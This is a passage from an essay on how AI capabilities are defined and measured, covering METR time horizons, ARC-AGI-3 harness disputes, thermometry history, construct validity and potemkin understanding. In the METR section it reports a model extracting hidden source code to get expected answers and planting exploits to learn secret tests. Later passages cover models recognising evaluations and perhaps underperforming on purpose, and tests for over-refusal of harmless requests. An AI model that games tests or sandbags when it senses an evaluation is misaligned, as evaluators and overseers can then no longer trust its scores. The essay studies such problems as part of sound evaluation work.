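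The distinction between competence and performance also matters to engineers. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe a model whose score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, nearly halved after further training. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a bug had prevented the training from teaching it when to stop. With the bug fixed, training on the same data gave a score of 66 instead of 25, higher than before the extra training. Someone who equated reasoning ability with the score would have wrongly concluded that the model had become worse at reasoning, and perhaps looked for better data.

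### Hard cases for "trying"

The check depends on knowing which changes should affect the answer. That's easy for sums, but almost any change to a sentence affects its translation, so a tester may struggle to find one that should make no difference. It's also unclear how much she must reword a question to be confident that the model hasn't memorised the answer.

A harder problem is that two abilities might produce the same outputs in every possible test. Harding and Sharadin give the example of genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. They admit that their behavioural check couldn't distinguish these, and say that evaluators may need to look inside the model. Someone who thinks behavioural evaluation is always enough can use their definition, but Harding and Sharadin don't share that view.

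Another problem is the model that can't try. A man who is terrified of heights might easily cross a rope bridge if he tried, yet be unable to make himself try. Most people would say that he can't cross it. Similarly, if developers found a perfect way to train a model never to attempt hate speech, whatever anyone typed, it would be odd to say that the model could still produce it. Harding and Sharadin suggest revising the definition, drawing on work on human abilities, to require that some action leading to success be practically available. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of revision works. The problem is mostly theoretical for now, since no developer has such a training method.

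### A formula and its settings

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave out trying and define a capability by an average. A model *M* has the capability if

E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ τ

where *q* is a question drawn at random from a specified collection, *p* is a prompt drawn from another, *m* is the score on that question with that prompt, and τ is a threshold. E stands for the average over all the draws. They add that the average must be significantly above the threshold and must survive small changes of wording.

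They call a capability latent if prompting, or adjusting the model's internal activity, can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. In one experiment, they took a pattern of internal activity associated with step-by-step reasoning from one model and added it to a smaller model in the same family. The smaller model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any training, so they would say that some of the ability was already there.

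An invented example shows how much the choices matter. An accountancy firm wants to know whether a model can find the one wrong entry in a page of accounts, and decides that succeeding on 80% of pages is good enough. A tester tries the model on the same 1,000 pages in three ways.

| Elicitation | Pages right | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt: "Find the wrong entry" | 620 | Fails |
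| Best prompt found: three worked examples and an instruction to check every line | 830 | Passes |
| Brief fine-tuning on 200 other pages, then the plain prompt | 930 | Passes |

Harding and Sharadin would say that the model can find wrong entries, because it does so reliably with the best prompt. Under the averaging definition, the answer depends on which prompts are in the collection. If half are plain and half are the best prompt, the average is 72.5% and the model fails. If the collection contains only the best prompt and two light rewordings of it that score 81% and 70%, the average is 78% and the model still fails.

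The model might pass even with the plain prompt. Suppose that on 240 of the pages it got wrong, it named the largest figure on the page, and kept naming it when the tester moved the error elsewhere. By Harding and Sharadin's check, it wasn't trying to find the error on those pages, so the tester can exclude them. If all its other answers pass the check, it got 620 of the remaining 760 right, or nearly 82%. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the tester excludes more answers.

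Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new one, so by their account the 93% is strictly a result for the new model, not the original. They think it is still indirect evidence that the original already had the ability if the fine-tuning took very little training, though they don't say how little. People deciding whether to make the model downloadable should take the 93% seriously either way, because anyone who downloads it can do the same fine-tuning.

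Researchers argue about whether certain kinds of training create capabilities or only elicit them, and the answer to this too can depend on where the threshold for a capability is set. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define capability separately for each problem. A model lacks the capability if its chance of solving the problem is below about 2.3%, and has it if the chance is at least 12.5%, or one in eight. In their example, a model that gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, chance of getting them all right. Training that raises the rate for each step to 70% raises the overall chance to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the model now counts as having the capability.

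Wang and colleagues conclude that such training creates a new capability, based on experiments in which models trained only on single steps of unfamiliar algebra became able to solve problems with several steps. An opponent could accept these results and reply that the model could already do every step. The threshold below which a model counts as incapable also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. Wang and colleagues set it at 2.3% by dividing 3 by 128, which is roughly the highest success rate compatible with 128 failures in a row. With 2,000 attempts, the threshold would have been 0.15%, and the untrained model would no longer have counted as incapable. The dispute is verbal, at least in this example, and writing the definitions down makes that easier to see.

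### Eleven hours or 270

In 2026 two prominent evaluations produced very different results for the same model, depending on the evaluators' rules. One came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. Task length is the time a person would need, however quickly the model works.

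In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests.

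METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The top of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

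Harding and Sharadin's procedure would favour the figure of 71 hours. A model that steals the answer isn't trying to write the program, in their sense, so the tester should discard the attempt. But discarding such attempts leaves an interval too wide to be useful, and they advise caution in that situation. Their definition may correctly describe the capability without helping anyone measure it.

A customer who wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about models that evade restrictions should care more about the cases where the model succeeded in stealing one, though 270 hours doesn't measure that ability either, because METR's tasks test programming. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may affect how often a model cheats, so that rate may not be a fixed property of the model.

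In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that measurement was also becoming more difficult. According to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that recent models can finish work that takes a person about a week, but that none met the standard on work requiring judgement. Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but evaluators still have to decide how to count cheating.

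### One model, two harnesses

The other disagreement was about ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

OpenAI thought the harness was to blame for Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

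When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort each, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long histories as OpenAI recommends. The lowest score with the adapter was 96.7%, so if the passing standard were 80%, Astra would pass at every effort level with the adapter and fail at every level with the Standard harness.

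Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison gives each model the conditions that suit it best, since identical conditions may handicap one model more than another. This supports using the adapter, provided other companies' models get an equivalent. But they also think that sufficiently elaborate software around a model creates a new model. The adapter could be like turning on the light for Kevin, or like giving him an assistant who remembers vases for him.

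ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same minimal interface, and considers deciding what to remember part of the task. OpenAI considers the forgetting a defect in the test. They can agree about every score and still disagree about whether managing memory is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize decided to report both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains what each harness does.

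Reports can easily leave out the labels. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own coverage made this mistake. It also found that OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published post gave 99.99%. The 98.6% figure matches ARC Prize's result for the adapter at maximum effort, so even the label "Astra with the adapter" doesn't identify a single score.

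### Safety thresholds

Defining capabilities by what systems do works best in the safety frameworks of AI companies. These documents list levels of dangerous capability and the precautions the company will take when a model reaches them. In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, a model reaches the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this is either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress equal to a model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

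Mira and Jonas couldn't agree about whether a model understands arguments, but they could apply this threshold together because it only requires counting months. A model that speeds up research fivefold is just as dangerous even if Jonas is right that it understands nothing.

METR judged in June that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't meet the Critical threshold. It had no usable time horizon, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models. Testers can therefore judge whether a system meets a threshold without one agreed test, as long as they are honest and have access. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report.

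A later OpenAI model came closer. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for self-improvement, the level below Critical, and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not. As with the earlier judgement, the finding did not depend on whether either model understood its work.

One good prompt is enough to show the accountancy firm that the model can do a task, but a regulator often wants to know that the model can't, which means ruling out every prompt and harness that anyone might try. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. In Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute stresses that its results show the models' minimum capabilities and that the true level is probably higher. Because Pfungst knew how the horse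 Hans was getting his answers, he could show that Hans was unable to add. Evaluators rarely know that much about a language model, so a failure today may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

A model's behaviour during a test may also differ from its behaviour in use. thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model tries less hard when it recognises a test, its scores will understate what it can do. The usual check for effort may not reveal this, because a model that deliberately makes a few mistakes can still respond to every relevant change in the question.

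Test tasks can also overstate what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts from METR's chart suggest. A defender of behavioural evaluation can accept this and recommend measuring the real work.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate, from its work at Anthropic, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Someone who disagrees with her can challenge the estimate or her reading of "dramatic". More evidence would help with the estimate, but Anthropic redacted some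 of the findings that outsiders would need.

### Do the choices bring ontology back in?

For every evaluation described here, someone had to decide which questions to ask, which changes of wording shouldn't matter, whether stealing an answer counts as success, and where the model ends and the harness begins. A follower of Green could say that these choices bring back the ontology that evaluation was supposed to do without. METR, for example, can decline to count cheating as programming only because it already has some idea of what programming is.

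One reply is that evaluators can choose their definitions, state them, and report the results side by side. If METR says that Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours when cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours when it counts as success, the two statements don't conflict, and neither figure has to be the real time horizon.

Reporting several scores can also be more informative than reporting one. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested models that handle images and video as well as text. They divided complicated tasks into steps and scored each step under three conditions: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps it depends on, and with wrong ones. On the steps they classed as cognitive, the models averaged 0.41 without help, their worst result in any category. This made them look bad at reasoning, but with correct earlier answers they averaged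 0.72, which eliminated about half of their errors. On spatial and temporal steps, most of the errors remained even with correct earlier answers.

This reply is convincing when people's purpose determines which definition they should use, because they can then choose without a theory of the mind. The accountancy firm should look at results from the plain prompt if its staff will type plain prompts, and the security officer should look at the thefts.

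Defining a capability by what a system reliably does is less convincing when people want to generalise. An evaluator could define "Tuesday arithmetic" as adding correctly on Tuesdays and measure it very precisely, but the definition would give her no reason to expect a different result on Wednesday. Stipulating a category doesn't make its members alike. Hu and colleagues conclude that models have a more persistent weakness in spatial tasks than in cognitive ones, which is useful beyond their own questions only if the tasks in each group have something in common. Assuming that they do is a small ontological commitment that also bears on construct validity, but researchers can test it by checking whether the pattern holds on new tasks.

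Stipulation helps least with mental claims. People who ask whether a model understands arguments usually have no particular job in mind for it, so they have no practical reason to prefer one test over another. Mira and Jonas would be as divided after seeing a dozen carefully labelled scores as they were after seeing one. The defender of evaluation can say that they have nothing left to disagree about. The philosopher Ned Block would have sided with Jonas in rejecting that answer, because he thought a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent person and have no intelligence.

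## The case that tests and concepts can be improved together

Scientists have often started with a vague concept and a bad test and used each to improve the other. Green, by contrast, wanted psychologists to agree on their concepts before anyone judged a machine, while the defenders of evaluation would rather replace the concept with a stated test. If psychologists and AI researchers can improve their concepts and tests together, the lack of an agreed list of mental kinds is a reason to be careful about test results, but they don't need to wait for that list before judging machines.

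Temperature is the best example. Early students of heat agreed on little more than that some things are hotter than others, yet they had good thermometers before they had a good theory. This counts against Green's claim that physicists had long agreed on what they were trying to explain.

### How physicists learned to trust thermometers

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept his own standard "without any agreement or reference to one another". *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes, quotes this complaint and reproduces many tables from a book on the subject by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science. Makers later adopted common fixed points. They marked the liquid's level in melting ice and in boiling water, and divided the space between into equal degrees. All thermometers then agreed at 0 and 100, but not in between. When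 a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

At most one of them could be right, and it was hard to find out which. A physicist can't see temperature, so she infers it from the height of a liquid, which requires knowing the law that connects the two. To discover that law, she would have to compare heights with temperatures, but she can't measure temperatures until she knows the law. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A psychologist who wants to infer working memory from test scores has the same problem.

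Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, water boiled at 80, so he reasoned that equal amounts of boiling and ice-cold water should make a mixture at 40. In that mixture the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that mercury was the right liquid for thermometers. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. John Dalton thought the true temperature of such mixtures was higher than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy thought it was lower. Each relied on a different theory of caloric, the fluid that many scientists then wrongly believed heat to be.

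In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed none of these theories. He assumed only that an object can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type should give the same reading. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 and one made of another kind of glass read 360.5. Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities and heated them to about 340 degrees, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3.

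Regnault's air thermometer had a mercury thermometer inside it, which he used to correct for the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. He had just shown that mercury thermometers were unreliable, but their errors were small at the tubes' temperatures and affected very little of the air, so he could use a flawed instrument to build a better one. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

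Regnault didn't prove that air expands evenly as it gets hotter, and his tests stopped well below the heat of a furnace. Physicists settled the question only when thermodynamics gave them a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance, which they then used to correct the air thermometer. They could hardly have tested thermodynamics without the earlier thermometers.

AI researchers can apply Regnault's test to their own instruments. Two tests meant to measure the same ability should at least rank models in the same order. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examined tests of coreference, which measure whether a program can tell which words refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and "he". Researchers have used this task to evaluate language understanding since the 1960s. Porada found that the tests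 rank models differently and that their makers don't all define coreference the same way.

### Must the attribute exist?

Psychologists began working on their version of the problem in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished four types of validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained the type that applies when there is nothing better to check the test against. This is the case for an anxiety test, because nobody can compare its scores with anxiety itself in the way that an employer can compare typing test scores with how well people type at work.

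Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the theory and the instrument together. A theory of anxiety might imply that it rises before an exam, falls with treatment and makes it harder to concentrate. If scores on the anxiety test follow this pattern, psychologists have more reason to trust both the theory and the test. If they don't, the fault may lie with the theory, the test or the experiment, and psychologists have to work out which. Successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than successful predictions about similar ones. On this account, psychologists can start with a rough idea of what anxiety is, and they never finish validating the test.

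Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that this confused what validity is with how people find out about it. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Shoe size predicts reading ability among primary school children, because older children have bigger feet and read better. But reading ability doesn't affect shoe size, so shoe size isn't a valid test of reading.

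Their definition makes validity depend on ontology. If there is no such thing as understanding, no test of it is valid, however well it predicts. But a test can be valid without anyone knowing it, so the definition supports Green less than it seems to. Regnault's air thermometer responded to temperature while physicists still disagreed about what temperature was. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace had argued that air thermometers give the true temperature, which he took to be the density of free caloric in space. By Borsboom and colleagues' definition, no instrument has ever validly measured caloric, because caloric does not exist. Laplace was wrong about what a good instrument measured, and someone who calls a benchmark a test of "understanding" may be making the same mistake.

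### Equal scores, unequal abilities

The simplest statistical version of this idea is the one-factor model:

*X* = λ*W* + ε

Here *X* is a score, *W* is the ability behind it, and λ, called the loading, is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ability. The error ε covers luck and everything else that affects the score. Because *W* is never observed directly, psychologists call it a latent variable.

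Suppose that a test of the ability to follow arguments has a loading of 9 for people. Rosa, whose ability is 8, should score about 72. The loading may be 12 for language models, because they have read vast numbers of similar arguments. A model whose ability is 6 would then also score 72. Or the loading may be 9 for both, but the model has memorised answers worth 18 points, which raise its score from 54 to 72. In the worst case, the loading for models is zero, and all 72 points come from something other than the ability to follow arguments.

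Testers can compare the scores of people and models only if the test has measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies a definition from the psychometrician William Meredith. In the notation used here, it is

*F*(*X* | *W* = *w*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *W* = *w*)

where *F* is the distribution of scores and *g* is the group. In other words, once we know how able a test-taker is, learning whether it is a person or a model tells us nothing more about its likely score.

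Testers can't observe ability directly, so they compare how each group does on different questions. If people who get seven out of ten easy questions right usually get four out of ten hard ones, but models with seven easy answers also get seven hard ones, the questions don't work in the same way for both groups. This method can't detect a difference that is the same on every question. In Rosa's case, the loading was a third larger for models. If that were true of every question, the scores would look exactly as they would if the loadings were equal and the models a third more able, because ability has no units of its own. Thermometer makers could put every thermometer in the same melting ice, but psychologists have no equivalent reference point, so they have to assume that at least one question works equally well for both groups.

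Another difficulty is that the definition covers only populations that have the attribute, as *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. Anyone who asks whether a personality test is invariant between people and chatbots already assumes that chatbots have a personality.

Personality questionnaires have so far done badly on these checks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study of three models that tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. Their answers also didn't group into the "Big Five" personality traits, even where they were consistent enough to pass a standard reliability check. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared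 people with three models on two questionnaires and suggested that the traits these measure may not exist in models at all. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes indicated the opposite.

These questionnaires ask test-takers to describe themselves, for example as sociable, which is easy to do inaccurately. Tests of ability may work better, because a model can't get a sum right by claiming to be good at arithmetic, but researchers would have to check whether they do.

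### What AI benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers design benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model reduced these to 522. Then 29 experts read them and chose 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

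Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Just over half the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately well, and the review left out benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences.

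Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths word problems. A model may get a problem wrong because it misread the question, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic mistake, so they recommend measuring these skills separately. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school maths, but less so as a test of logical reasoning.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, defends constructs like "reasoning" against the charge of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. He replies that science is full of useful reifications, including gravity. He thinks a construct is justified if researchers share an understanding of what it means and have shown that their tests measure it, above all by using the results to predict what happens elsewhere. They also have to show this for each kind of test-taker. A dog would score zero on a written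 intelligence test because it can't read, so the score wouldn't show that it has no intelligence.

Burden wants evaluators to report properties of the system instead of success rates. The claim "it solved 80% of our mazes" depends on how hard the mazes were, whereas "it reliably solves mazes up to 20 squares wide" would stay true if someone added a thousand easy mazes to the test. To make the second claim, the evaluator needs some theory of what makes a maze hard.

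In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank the models similarly. Reasoning benchmarks did, but they agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks, so the scores gave little reason to think that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things. The pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. One explanation is that better models are better at nearly everything, an effect that Desai and colleagues didn't remove.

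A shared format, such as multiple choice or essays graded by another language model, also predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. This is a problem because agreement between tests is good evidence only when they could easily have disagreed. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred several other methods. According to NYU, each of those was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with one another. That agreement was evidence because different methods are unlikely to share the same mistake, whereas two multiple-choice tests might well share one.

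Some results were more encouraging because they showed what was wrong with particular tests. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to detect social bias, but it ranked models more like a reasoning test would. In one of its questions, Maria and John go to the gym and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Researchers can see this problem and write a better question without a finished theory of prejudice.

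### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that short exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If a student thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, all his haikus will be wrong in the same way, and a single question about syllables will reveal the mistake. Good exams are built from what they call keystones, which are minimal sets of questions that no one can answer correctly without understanding the concept.

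A model might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still get haikus wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades, and conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand as humans do. This condition is slightly too strong, because an exam can also be valid if it catches the misunderstandings that only models have.

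To look for them, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They used a definition as the keystone. If a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise examples of the concept, write its own, and edit others so that they did or didn't fit it. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then correctly said that its own lines didn't rhyme.

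The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "potemkin rate" measures how often they failed to use a concept after defining it correctly, and it was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing. The models were wrong on only a little over a quarter of the recognition questions. The reported rate is higher because guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance.

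One objection is that many students can recite a definition they can't use, so a definition shouldn't count as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correctly classified examples to the keystone, which helped only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and someone who gets each question right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing that. They also relied on examples to show that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail like this. Giving the same tasks to a group of people would have been better evidence, since the argument depends on a difference between people and models.

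They also ran an automatic check. A model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its own answers. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Each disagreement between an answer and its grade means one of them is wrong. On the same doubled scale, the average rate was 0.62, which the researchers consider a lower bound because a model may also mark its own wrong answers correct.

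Mancoridis and colleagues attribute the failures largely to incoherence, or holding conflicting ideas of the same concept. They measured this by asking models whether examples they had produced really fit the concept. GPT-4o scored 0.64, where 1 is as bad as guessing. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored only 0.04, even though its potemkin rates were about as high as the others'. It seems to have been consistently wrong, like a student who always writes haikus with 5-8-5 syllables.

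All these models are now old, but gaps of this kind haven't disappeared. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a character knows or believes with how well they use this to predict what the character will do. On one test, SimpleToM, the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. On another it never exceeded 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at prediction. Interventions such as asking for step-by-step reasoning closed part of the gap. Because the gap depends so heavily on the test, it is hard to interpret as a general lack of understanding, but it gives researchers a good reason to find out how the tests differ.

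### James Fodor's critique

In *Line Goes Up?* (2025), James Fodor argued that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what language models can do in general. He is not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

James Fodor's most durable point is about construct validity. FrontierMath, which introduced a set of very hard mathematics problems, said that they demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replied that this may be true for people, but nobody had shown that it was true for models. Chess once looked like a test of general intelligence, and computers now win at it without general intelligence. Better scores can't answer this objection, because it is about what the scores mean.

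He also had evidence that different things are difficult for models and for people. On GPQA, a set of science questions, human experts did about twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. Language models scored about the same on the easier questions as on the hardest. Testers look for this kind of pattern when they suspect that a test lacks measurement invariance. It shows that the test works differently for models than for people, but not that models lack knowledge of science.

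His claims that models were fragile have held up less well. He reported that GPT-4's score on a set of physics questions fell from 65% to 26% when researchers generated fresh versions, and that ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers when they reworded the questions. From results like these, he concluded that language models lacked robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2023 and 2024, but it may not hold for their successors.

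When FrontierMath was released in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems. Later models have done far better. James Fodor had suggested that models might do well on FrontierMath by using "complex but superficial heuristics for guessing the answers". The improvement makes it much harder to believe that the heuristics are superficial, but it does not help settle whether a model needs the same insight as a mathematician.

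He also complained about quality control, citing an analysis that found 30% of a Google dataset about emotions was mislabelled. Correcting mistakes like these makes scores more informative and doesn't require a new theory of emotion.

### One temperature, many kinds of understanding

Improving tests one at a time doesn't guarantee progress. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) warns that a benchmark's assumptions about the ability it tests determine what researchers can recognise as progress. If everyone builds models to pass the same tests and then revises the concept of reasoning to fit the models that pass, the tests and the concept will increasingly agree without getting closer to the truth. Regnault avoided this problem because he couldn't make the air in his thermometers behave as he wished.

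A more serious objection is that "understanding" may cover several abilities, whereas temperature is a single quantity. Regnault's air thermometers could give consistent readings because they all measured that quantity. If several types of thermometer had each passed his test but given different readings from one another, he couldn't have used the test to choose between them. In people, the abilities to follow an argument, explain it and notice when a new fact undermines it usually occur together. If they don't in models, tests of understanding may never converge, however much researchers improve them.

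The best reply is that heat wasn't one thing either. Scientists had to separate how hot something is from how much heat it contains and how much heat is needed to warm it by a degree. A thermometer in melting ice stays at 0°C while a fire underneath keeps supplying heat, which couldn't happen if heat and temperature were the same. Measurements like this helped scientists discover that they needed several concepts, and we don't consider that a failure of thermometry.

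Something similar has happened on a small scale in AI. Safety researchers used to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but a model could pass by refusing almost everything. They therefore wrote separate tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on tests of refusal tend to do badly on tests of over-refusal. They also found that they could predict models' answers much better by assuming two traits than by assuming one. Separating the traits was useful even though nobody had agreed on a theory of caution.

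If "understanding" divides in this way, better tests could tell Mira and Jonas which of its parts a model has. They might still disagree about which part deserves the name, and Jonas could insist that what matters is how the model produces its answers. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity partly supports him, since it counts a test as valid only if the attribute it measures causes the scores. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three psychologists, warns that a variable which explains why some people score higher than others needn't describe what happens inside any one of them. Similarly, a "reasoning" factor that separates strong models from weak ones wouldn't show that any of them reasons. To show that, researchers would need a theory of the process that leads from question to answer, and a way to find out whether that process takes place in the model.

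## The case that inner workings decide

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned her mother, it might reply "Tell me more about your family." *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) explains that ELIZA looked for keywords and returned stock responses, or repeated the user's words with "my" changed to "your". If it found no keyword, it went back to something the user had said earlier. Many users thought it understood them. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

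Some philosophers think a program could pass every behavioural test and still lack the ability being tested, because having an ability depends on the process that produces the behaviour. ELIZA doesn't show that behavioural evaluation is insufficient in this way. Anyone who reads its 200 lines of code can see that it doesn't understand anybody, but a few awkward questions would have revealed that too.

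### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981) gave this view its most famous example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because keyboards have a limited number of keys and people can type only so fast.
2. They delete every conversation in which the second speaker says something that isn't sensible.
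3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one, and types its next line.
4. The interrogator replies. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one, and types the next line. It continues like this until the hour is up.

Block imagined a machine that only looks up replies its programmers have already judged sensible. It could defend a sonnet as well as Turing's examination candidate did, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

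Nobody could build the table. If the interrogator sends just 14 messages, and each could be any of a million sentences, the machine needs a reply for each of 10⁸⁴ possible sequences of messages. That is roughly 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

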